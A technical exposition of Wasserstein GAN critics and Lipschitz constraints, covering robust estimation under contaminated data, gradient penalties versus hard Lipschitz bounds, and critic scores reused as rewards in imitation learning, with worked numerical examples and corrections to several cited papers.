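To turn the bound into a bound on a parameter, they use a particular critic in H. For a true mean θ*, this critic is the logistic function of u·(x − θ*), which increases in the direction u. Its average is exactly 1/2 if the generator is centred at θ*, and a small error in the direction u shifts the average roughly in proportion. If the difference in averages is small for every critic in H, the estimated mean must therefore be close to θ*. The argument needs symmetry but not an exactly Gaussian shape. Liu and Loh extend their results to elliptical distributions, which have the same elliptical contours as Gaussians but may have heavier tails.

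The table gives the resulting errors up to constant factors, for a fixed number of layers.

| Unknown parameter | Critic-based estimator | Lower bound for any estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | √(d/n) + ε | √(d/n) + ε |
| Mean with only s nonzero entries | √(s log(d/s)/n) + ε | √(s log(d/s)/n) + ε |
| Covariance matrix | √(d/n) + ε | √(d/n) + ε |
| Regression coefficients | (d/n)^(1/4) + √ε | √(d/n) + √ε |

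No estimator of the mean can avoid an error of order ε, because the adversary can move every sample by ε in the same direction, and the result looks exactly like clean data with a different mean.

The √ε in the lower bound for regression appears to be wrong. In Liu and Loh's model, the inputs and output are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance matrix determines the coefficients. In a fixed dimension, the covariance result allows an estimate of that matrix with an error of order ε, which gives coefficients with an error of order ε too. For small ε, this is far less than √ε.

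### Estimators without a critic

Matching the lower bound doesn't mean that the critic is necessary. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, show that the ordinary sample mean is exactly optimal when the adversary has a Wasserstein-2 budget. If the variances of the d coordinates add up to at most dσ² and the adversary can coordinate its changes across samples, the worst-case mean squared error is

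(ε + σ√(d/n))²

and no estimator can improve on it, whatever the value of ε. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, this is 0.04. The worst attack pushes all the samples further in the direction in which their mean is already wrong. Chao and Dobriban prove a similar result for linear regression with fixed inputs and corrupted outputs, where ordinary least squares has the lowest possible worst-case prediction error.

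The sample mean also achieves the best rate under W1. The average distance between a corrupted sample and the clean one it replaced is at most ε, so the sample mean moves by at most ε on average, and its expected error is at most ε plus the usual sampling error. Liu and Loh's guarantee is stronger because it fails only with exponentially small probability, while a few extreme samples can occasionally move the sample mean far from the true mean.

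Covariance is different because it depends on squares, and the squaring function has no Lipschitz bound. Moving 0.01% of the mass by 1,000 units changes the distribution by only 0.1 in W1, but adds about 100 to the average square. So even for small ε, the error in the sample covariance can be arbitrarily large, while the critic-based estimate stays within order ε of the truth.

### Liu and Loh's simulations

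Liu and Loh drew 90% of the training data from a standard Gaussian and the other 10% from a contaminating distribution. The table shows the squared error of the estimated mean with 10,000 samples. The figures for the critic-based estimator are averages over ten runs.

| Contaminating distribution | Dimensions | Critic-based estimator | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 10 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
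| Cauchy | 80 | 0.17 | 32.6 |
| Gaussian, shifted by 2 in every coordinate | 10 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian, shifted by 2 in every coordinate | 80 | 0.49 | 3.21 |
| Gumbel (mildly skewed) | 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gumbel | 80 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The critic helps most against the Cauchy distribution, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because Cauchy tails are so heavy that the W1 distance between the mixture and the clean Gaussian is infinite. The critics' limited range better explains the benefit. Because their scores span at most 2, replacing a tenth of the data changes a critic's mean by at most 0.2, wherever the new samples lie. If outliers make up a share α of the data, the same proof works with 4α in place of Bε/2.

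The shifted Gaussian also shows the effect of the limited range. In 80 dimensions, that mixture is at a W1 distance of 1.79 from the clean data, and the square of that distance, 3.2, is almost exactly the sample mean's error. An adversary who moved every sample equally to reach the same W1 distance could force an error of that order on any estimator. But here only a tenth of the samples are corrupted, and the critic-based error is only 0.49.

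With Gumbel contamination, the sample mean did better than Liu and Loh's estimator in 14 of the 16 combinations of dimension and sample size, although they write that their estimator consistently beats the sample mean.

Their other simulations are less encouraging than they look beside standard estimators, because an estimate of zero would have been more accurate than the critic-based one. For covariance, the critic-based errors mostly lay between 1.5 and 9.1, while those of the sample covariance ran from 10.6 to almost 7 million. The true covariance was the identity matrix, which has norm 1, so an estimate of zero would have been closer in every case. For regression, the critic-based estimator beat least squares in 10 of 16 settings with 20% contamination, but in all 16 its error was larger than the length of the true coefficient vector, which was only 0.14 to 0.4.

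### Why outliers defeat a slope limit

Robust statistics has traditionally focused on outliers. In Huber's 1964 contamination model, a share α of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest is clean. If the clean data are at 3 and an adversary moves 1% of them by 1,000 units, to 1,003, the W1 distance between the clean and corrupted data is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Moving every sample by one unit would produce a W1 distance of only 1.

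If 99% of the training samples are 3 and the other 1% are outliers at 1,003, a critic with slope 1 can score the outliers 1,000 higher than the rest, which contributes 10 to the difference in mean scores. A generator that always outputs 3 has a mismatch of 10, even though it reproduces the clean data perfectly. One that places 1% of its output at 1,003 and the rest at 3 has a mismatch of 0, so training favours copying the outliers. Lowering the slope limit doesn't help, because in a Wasserstein GAN it rescales every mismatch by the same factor.

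A restricted generator can resist outliers to some extent. If it could output only one value, the best choice would be the median of the data, which is still 3. But Liu and Loh cite a proof that the Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for estimating a mean under Huber's model. Earlier work showed that GANs based on total variation or the Jensen–Shannon divergence can achieve the optimal rate. Moving 1% of the data any distance changes total variation by at most 1%.

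### A Wasserstein distance that ignores outliers

Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, combine the two distances. Their robust distance is the smallest W1 distance to the generator's output that one can reach by changing at most a share α of the data:

W1^α(Q, µ) = inf over Q′ with TV(Q′, Q) ≤ α of W1(Q′, µ)

TV is total variation on a 0-to-1 scale. Equivalently, one can discard a share α of the mass from each distribution and transport only the rest, which is called partial optimal transport. In the example with 1% of the data at 1,003, setting α = 1% reduces the distance between the clean and corrupted data to 0.

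Nietert and colleagues prove that this distance also has a formula in terms of critics:

W1^α(Q, µ) = sup over 1-Lipschitz h of E_Q[h] − E_µ[h] − α(sup h − inf h)

The robust objective differs from the ordinary Wasserstein objective only by a penalty of α times the critic's range. If the generator outputs 0, while 99% of the data are at 3 and 1% at 1,003, the ordinary W1 distance is 13, and the critic h(x) = x attains it. With the penalty at α = 1%, a critic that rises from 0 to 3 and then stays flat scores 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, which is optimal. Letting it rise by a further t towards the outliers would add 0.01t to both the difference in means and the penalty, leaving the score unchanged. In general, the mass that the robust distance discards from the data lies where an optimal critic is at its maximum.

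Husain's penalty for a total-variation ball is also proportional to the critic's range. He adds the penalty because his adversary picks the worst distribution in the ball, whereas the robust distance subtracts it because it is measured from the distribution in the ball that is closest to the generator's output.

Nietert and colleagues estimate the clean distribution by choosing the member of a known family with the smallest robust distance to the corrupted data. The family must limit how much mass can lie far away, since otherwise the 1% at 1,003 might be genuine. If the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the W1 error is of order σ√(dα) even with unlimited data, and they prove that no estimator can achieve a better order. Finite data add a sampling error that shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/d).

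### Image generators trained on contaminated data

For GAN training, Nietert and colleagues use a version that discards mass only from the data. The critic then maximises

E_Q[h]/(1 − α) − E_µ[h] − (α/(1 − α))·sup h

In practice, the highest score in the current batch of training samples replaces the supremum, so the change takes one line of code. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term. That must be a misprint, because adding a constant to the critic would then raise the objective without limit.)

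They first trained two Wasserstein GANs with gradient penalty on a mixture of 80% MNIST digits and 20% random noise, then two copies of StyleGAN 2, a more advanced image generator, on 80% celebrity faces and 20% MNIST digits. In each pair, one model used the modified objective with α = 0.25. The ordinary models reproduced the contamination, while the modified ones produced largely clean samples. The evidence is sample images, without a numerical score.

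Nietert and colleagues did report scores for a third experiment. They mixed 95% CIFAR-10 photographs with 5% random noise, set α = 0.07, and compared their results with those of two earlier robust GANs. The table shows the FID against clean photographs, where lower is better.

| Training batches | Modified objective | Balaji and colleagues' robust GAN | Staerman and colleagues' robust GAN | Ordinary Wasserstein GAN |
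|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| 60,000 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| 100,000 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 31.4 |

The modified objective did best throughout, without tuning of the other settings. Staerman and colleagues' GAN has a different architecture, which probably explains part of its poor result. The comparison also includes no run on clean photographs, so some of the improvement could come from a general benefit of penalising the critic's range. In all three experiments, α was slightly above the true share of outliers, which a practitioner usually wouldn't know.

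The theory doesn't fully explain these results, as Nietert and colleagues point out. A flexible generator may be able to produce both the clean distribution and the contaminated one, and both minimise the robust objective. In the example with 1% of the data at 1,003, a generator that always outputs 3 and one that copies the outliers both have a robust distance of 0, so the objective no longer favours copying the outliers but doesn't penalise it either. Something in training must favour the cleaner solution, and Nietert and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

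### Outliers and small movements together

Real data may contain both kinds of corruption, as when a new scanner darkens every image and a few files are corrupt. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, let the adversary replace a share α of the samples and move the rest by an average of at most ρ. They note that if the adversary can only make small movements, learning the distribution is trivial because the corrupted sample is already an optimal estimate.

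For the combined problem, their algorithm achieves a W1 error of order √(αd) + ρ, plus sampling error, if the clean data have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. If we only need the distribution along a single direction, √α replaces √(αd). With α = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the two corruption terms add up to 0.2 along one direction and 1.1 in 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm runs efficiently and uses no critic. It finds directions in which the data vary more than clean data should, and filters out samples that cause the excess variation. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) extends this line of work to a stronger adversary. Nietert and colleagues, who designed their robust distance for training Wasserstein GANs, say the filtering method doesn't carry over to that task.

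## Does a gradient penalty give the same guarantee as a hard Lipschitz bound?

A gradient penalty does not give the same guarantee, because it only penalizes steep slopes at the points sampled during training. The guarantees so far need the critic's slope to stay at or below some number L everywhere, which a network's architecture can ensure. Under the usual penalty for Wasserstein GANs, the best critic has a slope above 1 wherever mass has to move. Gradient penalties do give a robustness guarantee, but it is usually approximate and covers smaller balls than the Wasserstein-1 ball.

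### Limits built into the network

A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Most activation functions have a slope of at most 1, so the product of the spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz bound L for the whole network.

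Weight clipping limits the product of the layers' norms indirectly. If every weight lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a norm of at most 5.12, and three such layers have a constant of at most 134. But a layer only reaches 5.12 if all its weights are at the limit and every row equals the first row or its negative. If the signs are random, its norm is about 0.45, and three such layers have a constant of at most 0.09. So clipping gives a global bound, but it may be far above the true slope. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, point out that clipped networks cover only part of the set of functions with slope at most L. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, prove for a standard architecture that this part generally doesn't include the optimal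 critic.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its norm, which brings the product of the matrices' norms close to 1. The estimate usually comes from a few steps of the power method, so the bound strictly holds only once the method has converged.

Even with exact norms, the product of the layer norms can overestimate the slope. Take a network whose first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). A ReLU activation replaces the negative entry with 0, and the last layer adds the two entries and divides by √2. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the bound is L = 1, but the output is |x|/2, whose steepest slope is 1/2. Any network with one hidden ReLU layer needs a product of at least 2 to output |x|. This matters for critics because Petzka and colleagues prove that −|x| is an optimal Wasserstein critic when the real data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the generated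 samples follow an equal mixture of two copies of that curve, centred at −1 and 1.

Sorting activations avoid this loss. If the network above sorts the pair instead of replacing its negative entry, and the last layer subtracts the smaller entry from the larger, the output is |x| and the product of the norms is still 1. Sorting only reorders the entries, so it preserves the length of the vector. Orthogonal weight matrices also preserve length, so the two combine naturally.

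Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get orthogonal layers, one of which is to penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, each step on this penalty changes a singular value s of W (a factor by which W stretches some direction) to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. But the steps on the critic's own loss keep moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the layers are only nearly orthogonal and the Lipschitz bound isn't strict.

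Another approach is to compute the weights from free parameters by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation whatever the value of θ. Convolutions are harder. Some methods apply the formula separately at each spatial frequency, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

Lastly, the optimiser can move the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such method for convolution kernels. LipNeXt, a large certified classifier by Hu and colleagues, avoids needing one by mixing channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifting the image by a fixed amount and then undoing the mixing.

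One can also train a critic without limiting its Lipschitz constant and try to compute the constant afterwards. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and even deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction is stable within a given radius is NP-complete. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but for an ordinary trained network it is usually so large that the certificates are almost useless. A gradient penalty doesn't limit these norms, so a critic trained with one has the same problem.

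### Attention layers

The product rule fails for standard attention layers because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Suppose the three tokens are the numbers t, s and −s, and all the layer's learned weights are 1. At t = 0, the slope of the first output with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3. This is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single L bounds the slope for all inputs.

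Brau and colleagues review several repairs. Replacing the products with negative squared distances makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz bound, including layer normalisation, whose slope grows without limit as a token's entries approach equality. These designs have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. As of their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

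### Penalties at points between real and generated samples

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* introduced the most widely used gradient penalty. Training draws a real sample and a generated sample independently, picks a random point z on the line between them and charges the critic if its slope at z differs from 1. With σ for the distribution of these points, the critic maximises

E_P[h] − E_µ[h] − (λ/2)·E_σ[(|∇h(z)| − 1)²]

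Here λ is twice the weight that programmers normally quote, so the usual weight of 10 corresponds to λ = 20.

The target of 1 comes from a property of Kantorovich potentials. If an optimal transport plan moves mass from y to x, the potential rises at slope 1 along the line between them. Petzka and colleagues object that the penalty draws x and y independently, and the potential may rise much more slowly between two points that the plan doesn't match.

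Training with a gradient penalty can lead to a less accurate critic, as in the earlier example with real data at 1 and 11 and generated samples at 0 and 10. Two critics reached the optimal difference in means of 1. One was x − 5.5, which misclassifies half the samples, and the other was 0.5 at the real points and −0.5 at the generated ones, which makes no errors. If the second critic falls in a straight line between 1 and 10, its slope there is only −1/9. About 45% of the sampled points lie in that stretch, so the penalty is 3.6 and the critic's total drops to −2.6. The critic x − 5.5 has no penalty, so its total stays at 1.

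A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 between the two points would avoid the penalty. In any number of dimensions, finite sets of samples have an optimal critic with slope 1 almost everywhere, built from cones centred on the generated samples. But such critics have many sharp corners, and Petzka and colleagues argue that it is hard for a smooth network to keep a slope of 1 near a corner. For example, the optimal critic −|x| has a corner at 0, where any smooth approximation must flatten out.

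They recommend penalizing only slopes above 1, replacing (|∇h(z)| − 1)² with 0 wherever the slope is below 1. In their experiments, this one-sided penalty made training more stable and less sensitive to λ, although many practitioners still use the two-sided version. In the four-point example, the one-sided penalty is 0 for both critics.

### What a penalised critic computes

Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, found what the one-sided penalty computes. Their theorem describes transport as a flow w, which gives the direction and amount of mass passing through each point on its way from the generator's distribution to the data. For any such flow, the difference between the critic's means is the integral of ∇h · w, which is at most the integral of |∇h|·|w|. If the critic has slope s at some point, its gain there minus the penalty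 is therefore at most

s|w| − (λ/2)σ(s − 1)²

for s above 1, where σ is the density of sampled points. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best slope:

s = 1 + |w|/(λσ)

At this slope, the expression equals |w| + |w|²/(2λσ). For each flow, integrating it over space gives an upper bound on the objective for any critic. Milne and Nachman prove that the lowest of these bounds equals the supremum over critics.

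The integral of |w| measures ordinary transport, as mass times distance. The second term adds an amount for congestion, which grows with the square of the flow and is smaller where the penalty samples more points. Milne and Nachman compare σ to a local speed limit.

The equality holds if P and µ have bounded densities on a bounded convex region. The slope formula also requires one density to stay above a positive constant throughout the region and the other to vanish near the boundary. The formula then holds at almost every point where the flow is nonzero. If a critic falls slightly short of the maximum, the theorem also shows that the squared error between its implied flow and the true one is at most proportional to the shortfall.

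Whenever the two distributions differ, the result exceeds W1 for every finite λ. To see why, multiply a Kantorovich potential by s > 1. The difference in means becomes sW1, and the penalty is at most (λ/2)(s − 1)², because the potential's slope is never above 1. Choosing s = 1 + W1/λ gives a total of at least

W1 + W1²/(2λ)

so the error shrinks no faster than 1/λ as λ grows. Milne and Nachman prove a bound of the same form, with a constant that depends on the largest value of σ.

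For a small case, put all the data at 3 and all the generated samples at 0. The sampled points are spread evenly between 0 and 3, so σ = 1/3, and all the mass crosses every point, so |w| = 1. With λ = 20, the best slope is 1 + 3/20 = 1.15 and the objective is 3.225, although W1 is 3. (Point masses have no densities, but on a line we can check this directly by maximising 3s − 10(s − 1)².)

After centring, this critic is 1.15(x − 1.5), and its score at 3 is 1.725. A certificate that assumes L = 1 would imply a positive score at every input less than 1.725 away, but the score at 1.4, which is 1.6 away, is negative. The bound on the mean score fails too. With ε = 0.3, the lower bound would be 1.425, but moving all the data to 2.7 reduces the mean score to 1.38.

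The error can be much larger if the penalty rarely samples the lines between images that the optimal transport plan matches. Suppose there are 100 real and 100 generated images. Each real image has a generated near-copy at distance 1, and all other pairs of a real and a generated image are 10 apart, so W1 = 1. The penalty samples real and generated images independently, so only 1% of its draws pair an image with its near-copy. With λ = 20, a sufficiently flexible critic maximizes the objective by scoring each real image 6 higher than its near-copy. Its slope is then 6 between an image and its near-copy, and 0.6 along the other lines, which incurs no penalty. The objective is 6 − 10 × 1% × 5² = 3.5, more than three times W1.

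After centring, this critic gives real images a score of 3 and generated images a score of −3. Assuming L = 1 would certify every real image to a radius of 3, even though a generated image with the opposite score lies at distance 1. An ordinary network may be too smooth for its score to change this steeply between sampled points, but the penalty does not prevent it.

### Looking for the steepest direction

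Petzka et al. and Gao et al. also consider a penalty on the average slope between a real sample and a generated one. This penalty doesn't detect a steep step between the two. If the samples are at 0 and 3, and the critic is flat except for a rise of 3 within a distance of 0.01 between them, the average slope is 1, so the penalty is zero even though L is 300.

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation searches from a sampled point x for the displacement r that maximises |h(x + r) − h(x)|/|r|, then penalises the critic by the square of the amount by which this ratio exceeds 1. If the search found the near-copy from every image in the example above, the penalty would apply to the steep slope on every draw, and the best slope between near-copies would drop from 6 to 1.05.

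The steepest pair that a search finds gives only a lower bound on L, so there is still no guarantee. Even with a perfect search, the best slope in the example stays above 1, because a small violation raises the critic's objective by more than the penalty lowers it.

### Measured distances and margins

Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Milne and Nachman cite tests by Mallasto and colleagues in which critics with a gradient penalty tended to overestimate W1 on simple discrete problems. Pinetz and colleagues observed the same and found that the estimate tended to approach W1 only as λ became very large.

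Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, write instead that the two-sided penalty gives only a lower bound on W1. This isn't true in general for the best critic. With the data at 3 and the generated samples at 0, W1 is 3, but the best critic has a slope above 1, so the two-sided penalty gives 3.225, as the one-sided penalty does. A trained network may still underestimate W1 if it falls far enough short of the best critic.

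A poor estimate of W1 may not hurt the generator. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that Wasserstein GANs work because they fail to compute W1. Training compares small batches of samples. On average, a batch of real images is closer to the dataset's average image than to another batch of real images, so an exact W1 critic could reward a generator for producing that blurry average every time. Milne and Nachman suggest that congestion discourages this, since sending all the mass to one point creates heavy traffic around it, but they haven't proved it.

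Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas explain the benefit of gradient penalties in terms of margins, the distances from samples to the classifier's boundary. To first order, a sample's margin is |h(x)|/|∇h(x)|, so separating the classes while keeping gradients small should produce large margins. They tested this on two classes of points, one arranged in a spiral and the other in the same spiral enlarged by 50%. Without a penalty, the average margin was between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on how they measured distance. With various gradient penalties, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.85, and two-sided penalties mostly gave larger margins than one-sided ones.

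This is good evidence that penalised classifiers keep their boundaries further from the data. But the formula is an approximation and can't replace a certificate. For example, if a critic is flat at a sample and drops sharply just beside it, the estimated margin is infinite.

### Gradient norms and Wasserstein balls of higher order

Gradients at the data do determine the worst case, approximately, for an adversary who can't move a few samples very far. The Wasserstein distance of order p limits such moves:

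W_p(P, Q) = (inf over γ of E_γ[d(x, y)^p])^(1/p)

The usual Wasserstein distance has p = 1. With that order and ε = 0.3, the adversary can move a thousandth of the mass by up to 300. With p = 2, it can move the same mass by at most 9.5, and with p = ∞, it can't move any mass further than 0.3. For the same radius, a ball of higher order is contained in one of lower order.

Suppose that the adversary moves a sample at x by a small distance δ(x) in the direction in which h increases fastest. The mean rises by about E_P[|∇h|·δ], and the budget requires E_P[δ^p] ≤ ε^p. By Hölder's inequality, the best plan makes δ proportional to |∇h|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The result is

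sup over Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ ε of E_Q[h] = E_P[h] + ε·(E_P[|∇h|^q])^(1/q) + o(ε)

where o(ε) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. Kuhn and colleagues give conditions for finite p above 1:

- over long distances, h grows no faster than a multiple of the distance to the power p
- the gradient of h is itself Lipschitz
- the means of |∇h|^q and |∇h|^(2q−2) under P are finite

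They state the result for any convex domain, but it also requires that the adversary can move the data in the direction that increases h without leaving the domain. If inputs lie between 0 and 3 and all the data are at 3, the mean of h(x) = x can't rise, but the formula gives an increase of ε. Images with fully black or fully white pixels also lie on the edge of their domain. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the domain to be all of R^n.

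The table shows the penalty for three values of p. The last column is for a critic with slope 1 at 1% of the data points and 0.1 at the rest.

| p | q | Penalty per unit of ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | Mean slope at the data | 0.109 |
| 2 | 2 | Root mean square slope at the data | 0.141 |
| 1 | ∞ | Largest slope at any data point | 1 |

The last row is unreliable because a W1 adversary can move a little mass far away, to places where the critic is steeper than at any data point. With the data at −3, the hard sigmoid has slope 0 at the data, but its worst-case mean still rises by ε/4. Gao and colleagues prove a version of the formula for p = 1 that holds as the number of samples grows and the radius shrinks to 0. If the samples eventually cover the steepest region, the largest slope among them approaches L, and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound. Their proof requires the data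 distribution to put some probability on that region, and in the hard sigmoid example it puts none there.

For a fixed radius, we need a limit on the remainder. If the gradient of h has Lipschitz constant M, Kuhn and colleagues give an upper bound for p = 2 that holds for every ε:

E_P[h] + ε·√(E_P[|∇h|²]) + ε²M/2

The function log(1 + e^x) has slope 1/2 at 0, and its gradient has Lipschitz constant M = 1/4. With all the data at 0 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.693 + 0.15 + 0.011 = 0.854. Moving all the data to 0.3 gives the same value to three decimal places. For p = 1, the worst case at the same radius was 0.993.

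Gao and colleagues also bound the remainder for less smooth functions. If the gradient changes between two points by at most a constant times their distance raised to the power κ, with κ between 0 and 1, and p is at least 1 + κ, the remainder is at most of order ε^(1+κ). Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet even this weaker condition, because their gradients jump. A ReLU critic is usually linear near each data point, so the first-order formula can still be accurate, but perhaps only for radii smaller than the distance to the nearest jump. Turning a gradient penalty into a certificate for a W2 ball would require a critic with smooth activations and a proven bound on M.

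### GAN penalties compared with the W2 term

Gao and colleagues used the formula to design a penalty for Wasserstein GANs. They let an adversary move the real data within a W2 ball to lower the critic's mean score, and replaced the worst case with its first-order approximation. The critic then maximises E_P[h] − E_µ[h] − ε·√(E_P[|∇h|²]). They also kept a penalty on average slopes above 1 between real and generated samples.

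On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' GAN trained faster than one with weight clipping and reached a higher Inception score. A GAN with only the penalty on average slopes did not converge. On photographs of cats, weight clipping produced images with little variety, and Gao and colleagues judged their images to be more realistic. These experiments measured image quality on unshifted data, so they didn't test the robustness that motivated the penalty. The published algorithm differs from the formula. It averages the gradient norms over a batch, which is the penalty for p = ∞. It also takes the gradient with respect to the weights instead of the image, which is presumably a misprint.

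Other common penalties share some features of the W2 term:

| Penalty | Where it measures slope | What it charges |
|---|---|---|
| W2 term | Real data | Root of the mean squared slope |
| Zero-centred | Real data, or points between real and generated samples | Mean squared slope |
| One-sided, target 1 | Points between real and generated samples | Mean squared excess over 1 |
| Two-sided, target 1 | Points between real and generated samples | Mean squared difference from 1 |

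A zero-centred penalty on real data comes closest, but it lacks the square root in the W2 term, so the implied radius depends on the critic. If G is the root mean square slope and the penalty is (γ/2)G², a small increase in G raises the penalty by γG times that increase. At the trained critic, the penalty therefore has the same effect as the W2 term with ε = γG. With γ = 0.1, the implied radius is 0.3 for a critic with G = 3 and 0.03 for one with G = 0.3.

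The two-sided penalty differs more from a hard Lipschitz bound than the one-sided penalty does. It expands to (|∇h| − 1)² = |∇h|² − 2|∇h| + 1, and the middle term lowers the penalty as the critic gets steeper. A critic with slope 0.1 at every sampled point has a penalty of 0.81, while one with slope 1 has a penalty of zero, even though an adversary can move the flatter critic's mean score only a tenth as far. The one-sided penalty is zero for both, so it does not favor the flatter critic.

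### Husain's reading of the zero-centred penalty

Husain interprets the zero-centred penalty without any approximation for small ε. The mean squared gradient quadruples when the critic doubles, so its square root behaves like a norm. It is the complexity measure of the Sobolev IPM, which compares distributions using functions whose mean squared gradient is at most 1 under a reference distribution R. For every Q in the Sobolev ball of radius ε around P,

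E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + ε·√(E_R[|∇h|²])

This bound has no remainder and doesn't need the gradient to be smooth, but the ball is different. The Sobolev distance from P to Q is at most the square root of the integral of |w|²/R for any flow w from P to Q, with equality for the best flow. This follows from the same integral as before and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The distance therefore measures only congestion, like the added term in Milne and Nachman's theorem.

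To compare the balls, we place the data at 3 and take R to be uniform between 0 and 3. The table gives the distances for two shifts.

| Shift | W1 | W2 | Sobolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data move to 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| A tenth of the data moves to 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

With ε = 0.3, the W1 ball contains both shifts, the W2 ball contains only the first, and the Sobolev ball contains only the second. A slight darkening of every image resembles the first shift, so it may lie outside the Sobolev ball even though each image barely changes. Because R has a total mass of 1, the Sobolev distance is never smaller than W1. The Sobolev ball therefore always lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius.

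The choice of R matters even more when the penalty measures slopes only at a finite set of training images. A function can be flat around each of these images and take any values elsewhere, and its mean squared gradient under R will still be 0. The Sobolev distance from P to any other distribution is then infinite. If P is the training set, the ball contains only P for every ε, so Husain's inequality gives no protection against any shift.

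## What happens when the critic's score is reused as a reward, a regulariser or an alignment signal?

A critic with a small Lipschitz constant gives similar scores to similar inputs, however the scores are used. But a system that reuses the score usually searches for something that scores well, and the result can change abruptly even when the score changes smoothly. Extending the guarantee from the score to the system therefore requires further assumptions. Imitation learning needs an assumption about how the environment responds to the agent, image reconstruction needs convexity, and domain adaptation needs the labels to match across domains.

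### Rewards in imitation learning

An imitation learner tries to copy an expert, such as a robot that can already walk, from recordings of the expert's actions in each state. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a critic learns to tell the expert's state–action pairs from the agent's, and its score becomes the agent's reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises value. Value is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and often 0.99.

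A Lipschitz reward limits how much the next reward can differ between two similar states. The value also depends on how far apart the agent's later states drift. Fix the policy, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the reward as a function of the state. Suppose that for any two states, the W1 distance between the distributions of the next state is at most κ times the distance between the states. After k steps the factor is at most κ^k, so by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality the expected rewards differ by at most Lκ^k per unit of initial distance. Adding up the discounted differences gives a Lipschitz constant for the value of at most

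L(1 + γκ + (γκ)² + …) = L / (1 − γκ)

provided that γκ is below 1. If an adversary then shifts the starting states by a Wasserstein distance of ε, the average value falls by at most εL/(1 − γκ). The table shows the bound on the value's slope for L = 1.

| κ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 18.2 | No finite bound |

In the last case, stopping every episode after 1,000 steps makes the bound finite but still above 10^18. A robot losing its balance is a typical case of κ above 1, since a small difference in posture can grow until it determines whether the robot falls.

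Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this growth "compounding variations". For deterministic environments and policies, they show that the value has Lipschitz constant δ/√(1 − γ²A²·max(1, B²)) if the quantity under the root is positive. Here δ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward as a function of state and action, A is the steepest slope of the next state as a function of both, and B is the steepest slope of the policy.

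That constant is too small, because the proof drops cross terms when it squares sums. If the state never changes, the policy always picks the same action, and the reward equals the state, then δ = A = 1 and B = 0, and the formula gives 7.1 for γ = 0.99. But the value is the state times 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, so its slope is 100. The triangle inequality gives a valid constant, δ/(1 − γA√(1 + B²)), as long as γA√(1 + B²) is below 1.

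Even the corrected condition can fail for a stable system, because it doesn't account for the policy counteracting the environment. Suppose the next state is 1.1 times the current state plus the action, and the policy's action is −0.5 times the state. Each step then shrinks the state to 0.6 times its size, so κ = 0.6, and if the reward equals the state, the value function has slope 2.5. But A is 1.49 and B is 0.5, so γA√(1 + B²) is 1.65 and the corrected formula gives no bound.

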